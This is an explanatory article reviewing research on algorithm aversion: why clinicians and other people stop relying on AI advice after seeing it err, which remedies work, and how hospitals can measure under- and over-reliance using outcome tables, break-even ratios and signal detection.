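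Under other conditions, people can adjust their reliance on an algorithm to match its quality. Tse and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people screening X-ray images of luggage relied more on the algorithms that performed better. Screening luggage is more like reading a chest X-ray than forecasting a share price is.

A much larger body of evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, all comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. They tested whether the combination did better in studies that gave outcome feedback, but only 10 of the 74 gave any. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback, and the median number of cases was 30.

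*Synergy* here means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the X-ray example, the program gets 90 films right and the doctor gets 80. If the doctor gets 88 right with the program's help, patients are much better off than with the doctor alone, but the synergy is negative because the program alone would have got 90.

Berger and colleagues express synergy in standard deviations, a measure of how much results ordinarily vary. Synergy averaged −0.17 in studies without feedback and +0.12 in studies with it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. They estimated the difference between the two kinds of study at 0.34, with a probable range of −0.01 to 0.69, so feedback may have had no effect or may have helped a good deal.

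The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answer, for example by marking the features that had led to it. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, a clearly negative result based on 148 comparisons. With both, it was +0.30, but that figure comes from only 24 comparisons, with a range of −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people need to find out whether the AI was right before its explanations can teach them when to trust it.

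None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked the factors that the earlier meta-analysis had recorded and found the same pattern, but they could not check unrecorded ones. They also found three studies with case-by-case results, in which participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals to learn from.

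Synergy measures accuracy, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether feedback stops people from abandoning an algorithm. A team could improve because people followed more good advice or because they caught more bad advice. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable, as it often is in clinical work.

### Mistakes on easy cases

Modern AI models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. A doctor who sees a program miss an obvious fracture might reasonably wonder what else it will miss. That mistake could therefore reduce the doctor's reliance on the program more than a miss on an X-ray that specialists had disagreed about.

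In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch a tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex.

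Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents each time it succeeded. The experimenters drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and everyone else kept their money. The best strategy under this rule is to bid what the chance is worth to you, so the bid is a good measure of how willing someone is to rely on the tool. It is also a much finer measure than the yes-or-no choice used in 2015.

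More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = .16). The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a difference of a few cents, which would be as large as the effect of two extra failures.

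Easy failures did lower people's general opinion of how useful AI is to them more than hard failures did, on a questionnaire given before and after. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. A failure on an easy case may therefore change what people think of a program more than whether they use it. A course planner who collects opinions at the end of a session could overestimate the change in behaviour.

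If the tool had kept succeeding as often as it did in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents across the groups, while the tool's value fell by 20. They were far too low among people who had seen a nearly perfect tool and roughly right among those who had seen it fail half the time. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. Still, there is no sign in the bids that people overreacted to each additional failure, and they seem to have undervalued the tool from the start.

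Everyone in this experiment saw at least one failure, so it can't show how much seeing a first failure reduces use. No one compared the tool with a person, either. Anthis and colleagues suggest that whether users can see a pattern in the failures may matter more than how difficult the failed case was. People rely on pocket calculators without hesitation because they know that calculators are very good at arithmetic and can't do anything else.

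### What people prefer before they see any mistakes

Much of the well-known research that seems to show that algorithm aversion is rare, or even that people prefer algorithms, tests whether people would rather take advice from a person or an algorithm before they know how well either performs. That is a different question from how people react after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from other people when they estimated a person's weight, forecast a song's place in the charts or predicted how attractive someone would find a face. Tse and colleagues point out that participants in such studies usually get no information about the algorithm's accuracy. They have to rely on their existing beliefs about algorithms, which are often favourable for numerical tasks.

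Participants in the 2015 experiments also preferred the model's forecasts to another person's when they had seen neither perform. A single experiment can therefore show algorithm appreciation before people have seen the algorithm's record and algorithm aversion afterwards.

Even the initial preference for algorithms may be weaker among hospital clinicians. Leffrang and colleagues note that in the 2019 experiments this preference shrank when people weighed the algorithm's estimate against their own instead of a stranger's, and when they were experts in the field. Both conditions apply to a consultant radiologist reading a chest film.

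The largest review of these preferences is *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, which covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants, according to the National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*. They set out to explain why people readily use AI for some tasks, such as forecasting share prices, but avoid it for others even where it performs better. In their theory, the preference depends on how capable people think AI is and how much they feel the task calls for personal treatment. This can help a hospital guess how staff will respond to a new program, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do after seeing the program fail.

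Suppose the doctors in one department follow 90 of every 100 reports from a program before a course on its failures, and 70 afterwards. In another department, the doctors follow 40 before the same course and 45 afterwards. The first department uses the program more both before and after the course, but it is the only one where the course reduced use.

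## Why a mistake costs an algorithm more than a person

Doctors who follow a program less after a course on its failures may have different reasons. Some expected a machine to be nearly perfect and found that it wasn't. Others think a colleague would learn from the same mistake but the program will keep repeating it. Course planners need to know which reasons apply, because telling doctors the program's error rate beforehand will make them less surprised by a failure but no more confident that the program can improve. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, and several may apply to the same doctor.

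### Expecting a near-perfect machine

In the late 1990s, psychologists working with the US Army had students look for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Each photograph appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier. The experimenters told students they would have help, either from a computer program that looked for contrasts suggesting a human being or from a previous participant's answers, and warned them that the helper was not perfect. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that students expected the program to make about 14 mistakes in 200 and the person about 46.

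With expectations like these, the same number of mistakes could make the program look bad and the person look good. If each made 30 mistakes, the program would have made twice as many as the students expected, and the person about a third fewer.

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, describe three studies with the same kind of task. Students trusted the program at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who heard a reason why it might go wrong trusted and relied on it more. (A shadow, for instance, might fool a detector that looks for contrasts.) A serious drawback is that the explanation also increased reliance when it was unwarranted. The explanation may have made mistakes seem excusable without helping students spot them.

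High expectations are only part of the explanation. The 2015 participants who had seen both records expected plenty of mistakes from the model, and most still bet on themselves. People also don't always stop using automation after a failure. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Part of the plant sometimes failed, but people rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a failure.

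Some people reject help for reasons that have little to do with machines. In one version of the Fort Sill task, students recorded their own answer before seeing the program's. At the end they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the program's, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random photographs. Of those who had just learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. When the experimenters asked for reasons in one of these experiments, 23% of students said they trusted the program less than themselves. Others felt they should be paid for their own work. Among students whose helper was a person, 44% gave this reason, compared with 17% of those helped by the program.

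Dzindolet and colleagues argue that how much people rely on a program depends on how good they think it is compared with how good they think they are. People tend to overrate themselves, so the obvious remedy is to show them their own record and the program's. In a later experiment with the photographs, students who received feedback showing that the program performed better were less inclined to reject it. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, however, seeing both records did not help.

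### Doubting that an algorithm can learn

A junior doctor who learns that they missed a fracture will probably look harder next time, but many people assume that a program won't learn from the same mistake. According to a later summary by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants in the 2015 experiments thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and noticing exceptions to a rule. Someone with these beliefs would expect an algorithm to keep making similar mistakes and a person to make fewer over time.

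Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies, committing to their analysis plans before collecting the data. They found that people avoided algorithms that had erred, partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it.

A one-word label may be enough to reduce algorithm aversion. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money on a financial or health-related task. People used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning". Once the accuracy of the advice passed a certain threshold, further improvement also increased use of the labelled algorithm more than use of the unlabelled one. This suggests that people with the labelled algorithm were still paying attention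 to how good the advice was, which is mildly reassuring.

Showing people that an algorithm has improved has had mixed effects. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) asked 195 people whether they would recommend human and AI candidates for jobs in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design. A graph showed each candidate's performance over time, which either stayed level or started lower and climbed to the same level. People preferred humans to AI when performance was level, but not when it improved. In an earlier experiment, 208 people judged photographs of an artist's or a machine's early and latest tattoos. Those participants showed no clear preference for humans, and they favoured a steady record over an improving one by about one point on a ten-point scale.

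Neither experiment showed people a particular mistake and then its correction, as a hospital would want to do. A rising line on a graph may also impress people for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the hope that it will keep rising.

The label could even backfire after an error hurts someone. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that when an algorithm's error harmed consumers and damaged a brand, consumers were less forgiving of the brand if the algorithm used machine learning or seemed human. This doesn't directly contradict the other studies, because blaming a company is different from refusing advice. But people may expect more of a system that can learn, so a label that attracts users may also make them angrier when the algorithm harms them.

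A hospital can use this remedy honestly only if the program does change. If the manufacturer has retrained it on the kind of film it missed, the hospital should tell doctors and show them how it now performs on similar films. If the program doesn't change between updates, calling it a learning system will lead doctors to believe that it has already corrected last month's mistake.

### Gambling on a perfect answer

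People may also choose a less accurate forecaster because it seems more likely to be exactly right. Suppose a program and an experienced nurse each forecast how many days ten patients will stay in hospital. The program is two days out for every patient. The nurse is exactly right for five patients and five days out for the other five. (The numbers are imaginary.)

| | Program | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
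| Errors for the ten patients, in days | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Exactly right | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average error | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average squared error | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Average square root of the error | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The program has the lower average error, and it does much better than the nurse when errors are squared, which assumes that large errors are especially harmful. The nurse does better in the last row, which uses square roots. There, each extra day of error counts for less than the one before, a pattern psychologists call *diminishing sensitivity*, so the step from perfect to one day out feels much bigger than the step from four days out to five. More generally, if an error of *e* days feels as bad as *e* raised to some power, anyone whose power is below about 0.76 will prefer the nurse in this example.

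In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people reacted less and less to each additional unit of error. People chose the forecaster they thought most likely to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, preferred the one whose performance varied more. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes an experiment in which people paid extra for a forecasting model that was perfect more often, even though its average performance and expected earnings were no better.

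Algorithm aversion grew as outcomes became harder to predict. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. When the outcome depended more on chance, even this algorithm was seldom exactly right, and more people chose their own forecasts, although these were subject to the same uncertainty. Some recognized that the algorithm would do better on average but believed they had a better chance of making a perfect forecast.

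This could explain why seeing a model's record makes people less willing to use it. After ten rounds of practice, people have seen that the model is hardly ever exactly right, but they can still hope to be exactly right themselves. But it doesn't explain everyone's choice, because many of the 2015 participants bet against the model even when they thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

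The theory also applies better to some medical tasks than to others. It fits tasks where errors vary in size, such as forecasting a length of stay or suggesting a dose. When a program reports only whether a patient has pneumonia, each answer is either right or wrong, so the forecaster most likely to be perfect is also the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The theory therefore can't explain why a doctor would reject a more accurate program for that task.

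Where errors vary in size, a course could show how large the program's and the doctors' errors tend to be, and what the largest ones do to patients. Developers could instead give people the kind of forecast they like. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, a later series of 16 studies, uses the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common. A forecast of 3.2, the average, minimizes squared error but can never be exactly right. People tended to forecast numbers near the most common outcome, and they preferred models that did the same. Such a model might win more users, but it would also make larger errors, which would outweigh that benefit for insulin doses.

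### Missing what anyone could see

People who are good at hard cases are usually good at easy ones too, so a doctor who sees a colleague overlook an obvious fracture will reasonably doubt that colleague's opinion of a faint one. A program may find a faint fracture that most doctors miss and still miss an obvious one, so its mistake on an obvious fracture is weaker evidence of how it will do on a faint one.

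Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether people draw this conclusion anyway. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed either only easy-to-see targets or only hard-to-see ones. In another, it erred either on hard cases alone or on both hard and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. People who had seen the aid fail on easy cases trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the hard ones, where they most needed help. They also reported targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

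The 2026 experiment with a diagram-drawing tool found no clear difference between bids made after easy failures and bids made after hard ones. This may disagree with other findings because people find it hard to excuse an aid's failure when they can see the target themselves, whereas a diagram with three boxes is only simpler than one with seven. The bids also measured willingness to use the tool in general, not reliance on it for the hardest cases. For example, a doctor could keep using a program but ignore it on the films where it would help most.

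Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling people where the automation is weak, so that they can judge when it is likely to be more accurate than they are. A hospital might tell doctors that the program often misses fractures near the edge of the film, even obvious ones, but has a good record on faint fractures elsewhere. Besides excusing the error, this explanation helps doctors decide which reports to check.

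### Never learning that the advice was right

A doctor who rejects good advice may never find out that it was good. Suppose a program advises on which patients need a biopsy. It recommends biopsies for ten patients, but the doctor decides against them. It advises against biopsies for another ten, but the doctor does them anyway. Only the second ten patients have biopsy results, so only their cases can promptly show whether the doctor or the program was right. If six of the ten untested patients have cancer, the doctor may not learn for a long time that the program was right about them.

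Two management researchers, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, built a mathematical model of a decision maker who supervises a machine over many cases and is unsure at first whether the machine is better. The decision maker learns whether the machine was correct only after choosing to act, for example by doing a biopsy. The researchers call this *verification bias*. According to their summary, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, the decision maker can hesitate forever, never quite ignoring the machine but regularly overruling it. The decision maker can also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better.

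A doctor might overrule a program as often after ten years as after one, even without distrusting machines and while learning sensibly from every result that comes back.

The model contains no data from real doctors, so it shows what could happen but not how often it does. It also can't explain the 2015 results, because those participants saw the right answer after every practice case. And if doctors rejected a colleague's advice, that advice would go untested in the same way. The model is better at explaining why aversion lasts than why it starts or why it is stronger toward machines than toward people. A few memorable failures in a training session could lead doctors to overrule a program more often, and they would then have fewer chances to discover that it was right.

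The remedy is to follow up the cases in which doctors rejected the program's advice, including those where they did nothing. A department could check what later happened to patients whose biopsies the program recommended and the doctor declined, then report both the cancers and the false alarms to the doctors. This would take time, and some results would arrive months later, but it would give doctors information that reassurance about the program's average accuracy does not.

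### Departing from the usual way

People may see a failure of the usual method as bad luck, but a failure of a new method as the result of someone's choice. Tariq and colleagues use this difference to explain why their readers judged a college's algorithmic and human errors less unequally when algorithms were the established method. Earlier research had found that people forgive harm from inaction more easily than harm from action, and sticking with the usual method feels like inaction.

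In two studies with 1,199 people in all, one about college admissions and one about checking loudspeaker quality, participants read that a method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the industry used it, and that the system depended on it. These details were meant to make the method seem established. In some comparisons, describing algorithms as the norm removed the bias against them. The effect was especially strong when participants recommended which method to use in future. When algorithms were presented as the established choice, some of those recommendations even showed a bias against humans who erred.

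Dietvorst's work on forecasting suggests another way custom favors human judgment. Chicago Booth explains that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target instead of whether it beats the person they would otherwise rely on. In one study, participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually fell short of their goal. Similarly, a hospital that wants a program to be right 95% of the time would reject one that is right 90% of the time and keep using doctors who are right 80% of the time.

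Convention can't be the only cause, because readers of the admissions story still judged the algorithm more harshly when it was the established method. The researchers also changed three things at once, so a hospital can't tell whether long use, wide use or dependence on the system had the most effect. In real life, people learn a method's faults as they become familiar with it, which a short story can't reproduce.

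A course can apply the idea by asking what would happen without the program and showing doctors the error rate of ordinary practice next to the program's. Just presenting the program as normal is riskier. In the admissions story, the method that erred missed more than half of the students it was meant to find. A hospital should want its staff to object to a record like that, even if the method has been in use for a long time.

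### Changing the tool

Designers can also change the program or how people use it. The best-tested change is to let people adjust its forecasts. In the experiments on high school mathematics results, this more than doubled the share of people using the model, though people made limited use of this freedom. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. Of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, only 39% overruled all 10.

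In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts only slightly as when they could adjust them more. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, did not lose confidence in the model after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it after seeing the results. This second experiment is the most relevant to training because people saw the model's mistakes instead of only being told its error rate. Over time, people who could make only small adjustments forecast better than those who could change the forecasts as much as they liked.

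Most doctors can already reject any report, which gives them more freedom than the option to make small adjustments. Giving them the right to disagree is therefore unlikely to produce the jump seen in the laboratory, where the alternative was to hand over every decision. A doctor can slightly adjust a dose or a predicted length of stay, but not a diagnosis such as pneumonia.

There is stronger evidence for letting people adjust a program's forecasts than for showing them how it reasons, though showing them seems the more natural way to win them over. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* compared the two remedies. Its 280 participants forecast how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Some saw graphs of how the model used temperature, wind, time of day and other facts. Among participants who had to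 choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the graphs used it, compared with 60% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised use from 51% to 74%.

People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles against 116, but this too could be chance. The researchers calculate that detecting an effect so small would have taken about 1,300 participants. The graphs explained the model in general before the forecasting began, but they didn't explain individual forecasts, and nobody saw the model fail before choosing. The study therefore gives little reason to expect much from a diagram in an introductory lecture, but explaining a particular report could still help a doctor decide whether to believe it.

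Participants who saw every one of the model's forecasts and could change them freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, which was worse than the model alone. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its forecasts. Some departures from good advice are improvements, and counting every departure as aversion would miss them.

When advice appears may also matter. In the Fort Sill studies, students who saw the program's answer before giving their own erred on 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more over-reliance than under-reliance. The students who overwhelmingly preferred their own answers had recorded them before seeing the program's. These were separate experiments with different measures, so the order may not explain the difference. But a hospital that tries to prevent automation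 bias by requiring doctors to record their own reading first should check whether this also makes them more attached to that reading.

A program could also withhold its report when its confidence is low. If the chest X-ray program that gets 90 films in 100 right withheld its reports on 15 difficult films, including seven of the ten it would have got wrong, doctors would see three mistakes in 85 reports instead of ten in 100. If they accepted those reports and read the other 15 films with their usual 80% accuracy, they would get 94 of the 100 right. But films that are difficult for the program may also be difficult for doctors, and if they got only eight of the 15 right, the total would be 90, the same as the program alone.

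Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser that sometimes gives no advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. When the AI skipped some decisions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to accept the advice they did receive, while those who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept it less often. The researchers think that constant advice tires confident people, who must keep weighing it against their own opinion, and that less confident people feel left alone with a hard problem when the AI gives no advice.

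The AI stayed silent at random, and the quality of its advice was the same in both groups, so the experiment isolated people's reaction to silence. It did not test a program that stays silent when it is likely to be wrong. Exploratory results suggest that the confident group also accepted more of the advice that would have improved their decisions, and so became more accurate. "Confident" here describes people's opinion of themselves, not their professional training, so consultants and junior doctors won't necessarily divide the same way.

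The study also suggests that use can drop without any mistakes. Confident people with the constant adviser accepted less and less advice as the session went on, although the advice was always sound and nobody told them who had been right. If doctors use a program less a month after a course, they may be tired of it rather than put off by its mistakes.

### More use or better use

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If willingness to use an algorithm follows a bell curve, a typical person who received one of these remedies would be more willing to use the algorithm than about 59% of those who did not. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which would raise that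 figure to about 71%. Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

Those averages measure success as a reduction in aversion. Neither example helps a doctor tell a right report from a wrong one. A popular program can be wrong about a particular patient, and a message about its popularity will be just as persuasive in that case. The same problem arose at Fort Sill, where an explanation of the program's errors increased reliance on it even when that reliance wasn't warranted.

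One of the imaginary doctors who read chest films with the program came out of a course on its failures rejecting too many correct reports, and gets 84 films in 100 right. Another learned which reports to doubt, and gets 94 right. The hospital then tells both how many of their colleagues find the program useful, and both start accepting every report. Each now gets 90 films right. The message led the first doctor to read six more films correctly and the second to read four fewer, but a study that measured only how often they used the program would count both changes as successes.

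## How to measure overcorrection

A hospital can avoid that mistake by tracking how often doctors reach the right answer when the program is right, and how often they reach it when the program is wrong. If the hospital also knows how accurate the program is and how serious each kind of mistake is, it can tell whether doctors have overcorrected or have lost trust for good reason.

### Counting the four outcomes

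Every case that a doctor reads with the program belongs in one of four cells.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | Followed good advice | Rejected good advice (under-reliance) |
| **Program wrong** | Caught the error | Followed bad advice (over-reliance) |

These descriptions are exact only when there are two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. With more than two, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

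The doctor's overall accuracy depends on both rows:

accuracy = *a* × (share correct when the program is right) + (1 − *a*) × (share correct when the program is wrong)

Here *a* is the program's own accuracy. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, so *a* is 0.9. The hospital tries two courses on the program's failures, with these invented results:

| Doctors' right answers | Before training | After course A | After course B |
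|---|---|---|---|
| Program right (900 scans) | 873 (97%) | 864 (96%) | 810 (90%) |
| Program wrong (100 scans) | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 scans | 903 | 914 | 870 |

Course B doubles the number of errors that doctors catch, which gains them 30 right answers, but they lose 63 by rejecting more correct reports. They would now get more answers right by accepting every report, which would give them 900. Testing them only on the program's failures would hide the 63 lost answers and make Course B look like the better course.

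Doctors who took course A also trust the program less than before. They reject 86 reports instead of 57, but they get 11 more answers right, so their loss of trust is justified.

Researchers often fill in only part of the table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported a measure of over-reliance, but only eight reported one of under-reliance. A hospital that measured only over-reliance would choose course B.

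### The break-even ratio

Suppose a course raises the share of right answers by *g* percentage points when the program is wrong, and lowers it by *l* points when the program is right. The course improves overall accuracy if (1 − *a*) × *g* is greater than *a* × *l*, where *a* is the share of cases the program gets right, or equivalently if *g*/*l* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

For a program that is right 90% of the time, this break-even ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so each point lost on the scans it reads correctly cancels nine points gained on the scans it gets wrong. Course A gains 20 points and loses 1, a ratio of 20, which is well above break-even. Course B gains 30 and loses 7, a ratio of 4.3. To break even with that loss, it would have had to raise the share of errors caught from 30% to 93%.

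The ratio rises steeply as programs improve, from 4 for a program that is right 80% of the time to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If doctors reacted the same way to a program that was right 80% of the time, course B would slightly improve their accuracy. With a program right 96% of the time, even course A would lower it. A hospital therefore has to know how accurate the program is on its own patients, and should repeat the calculation after every major update.

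So far, every mistake has counted equally. If newly rejecting a right report does harm *r* on average, and newly catching a wrong one prevents harm *s*, the break-even ratio becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) × *r*/*s*. Suppose a missed disease does as much harm as ten false alarms. If course B led doctors to catch only diseases that the program had missed, and to lose right answers only by recalling healthy patients, the ratio would be 0.9 and the course would easily be worthwhile. If doctors instead caught only false alarms, and lost right answers only by sending sick patients home, the ratio would be 90.

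Real results would be mixed, so it is easier to count the two kinds of harm separately. Suppose the 30 errors newly caught after course B are 10 missed diseases and 20 false alarms, and the 63 right answers newly lost are 3 sick patients whom the program had correctly flagged and 60 healthy patients whom it had correctly cleared. Overall, doctors now miss 7 fewer diseases and raise 40 more false alarms. The course does more good than harm if a missed disease is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (40 divided by 7). If the hospital considers it ten times as bad, this is not overcorrection, even though accuracy has fallen from 90.3% to 87%. The hospital should set this ratio before anyone sees the results, because afterwards people will be tempted to choose one that makes the course a success.

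### More caution or better judgment

A doctor can catch more errors by becoming better at spotting them or just by rejecting more reports. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to notice an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

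The method needs only the share of right reports that doctors follow, *H*, and the share of wrong reports that they follow, *F*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means doctors are better at telling right reports from wrong ones, and a higher *c* means they are more reluctant to follow any report.

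| | Follow right reports | Follow wrong reports | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 70% | 1.36 | −1.20 |
| After course A | 96% | 50% | 1.75 | −0.88 |
| After course B | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

A third course that taught doctors only caution would leave their *d′* at 1.36. If it made them cautious enough to catch 50 of the 100 errors, they would follow only 91% of the right reports, and their total would be 871. Doctors who took course A also catch 50 errors, but their total is 914.

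Course B made doctors better at telling right reports from wrong ones (*d′* rose from 1.36 to 1.53), but it also made them much more reluctant to follow the program. If they had kept their new skill and their old willingness, they would have got about 911 scans right. A hospital with results like these might keep the lesson and work on restoring doctors' confidence in the program's ordinary reports. The estimate of 911 relies on an idealized model, in which right and wrong reports differ in how convincing they seem and both follow bell curves of equal width, so the hospital would also have to test the revised course.

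Accuracy and agreement figures can't show whether people have changed how much evidence they want before they accept an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on how people work with AI, where these measures miss any such change caused by a system's design.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to analyse more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of fake videos. It included only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because agreement reveals little about how people respond to advice. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right and in 20% of those in which it was wrong. In the formulas above, those averages give a *d′* of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling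 good advice from bad, and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take any advice.

The doctor from the first section shows how overcorrection affects accuracy. Alone, the doctor gets 80 films in 100 right, and the program gets 90 right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 72 films. On 8 more, only the doctor is right, and a doctor who reacts like the average participant keeps the right answer on 6.4 of them. On another 18, only the program is right, and the doctor switches to its answer on 6.1. With the program's help, the doctor gets about 85 films right, but would have got 90 by accepting every report and 98 by always knowing which answer to trust.

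Judging people from a table of outcomes also relies on hindsight, since a doctor who follows a wrong report may have had good reason to believe it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the same information and weighs it perfectly. They then calculate how well that ideal decision maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real people did. The performance lost to this restriction comes from following the AI too much or too little, and the rest of the gap between the ideal decision maker and the real people comes from following it on the wrong cases.

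Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so telling them to be more careful would have addressed the smaller problem.

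### Recording the first answer

Doctors can reach the right answer while ignoring the program. If a doctor already thinks an X-ray shows pneumonia and the program agrees, the final answer doesn't show whether the doctor would have followed the program had they disagreed. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice.

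*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use this first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person stays right, out of all cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. A doctor who gets correct advice on ten wrong answers and corrects six of them has a relative AI reliance of 60%.

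*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two into a single score by dividing the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. This ratio doesn't account for how often the AI is right. For all the scans in the invented example, it is 1.92 for course A and 2.25 for course B, so the harmful course scores higher.

A military experiment shows why a proper baseline matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

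On the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The study labels any rejection of correct AI advice "algorithm aversion". By that measure the groups were almost identical, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public.

Those percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, and the AI was wrong in about half of them. Many of the "rejections" of correct advice were probably rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so there was nothing to switch. Otherwise, the cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they count 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice.

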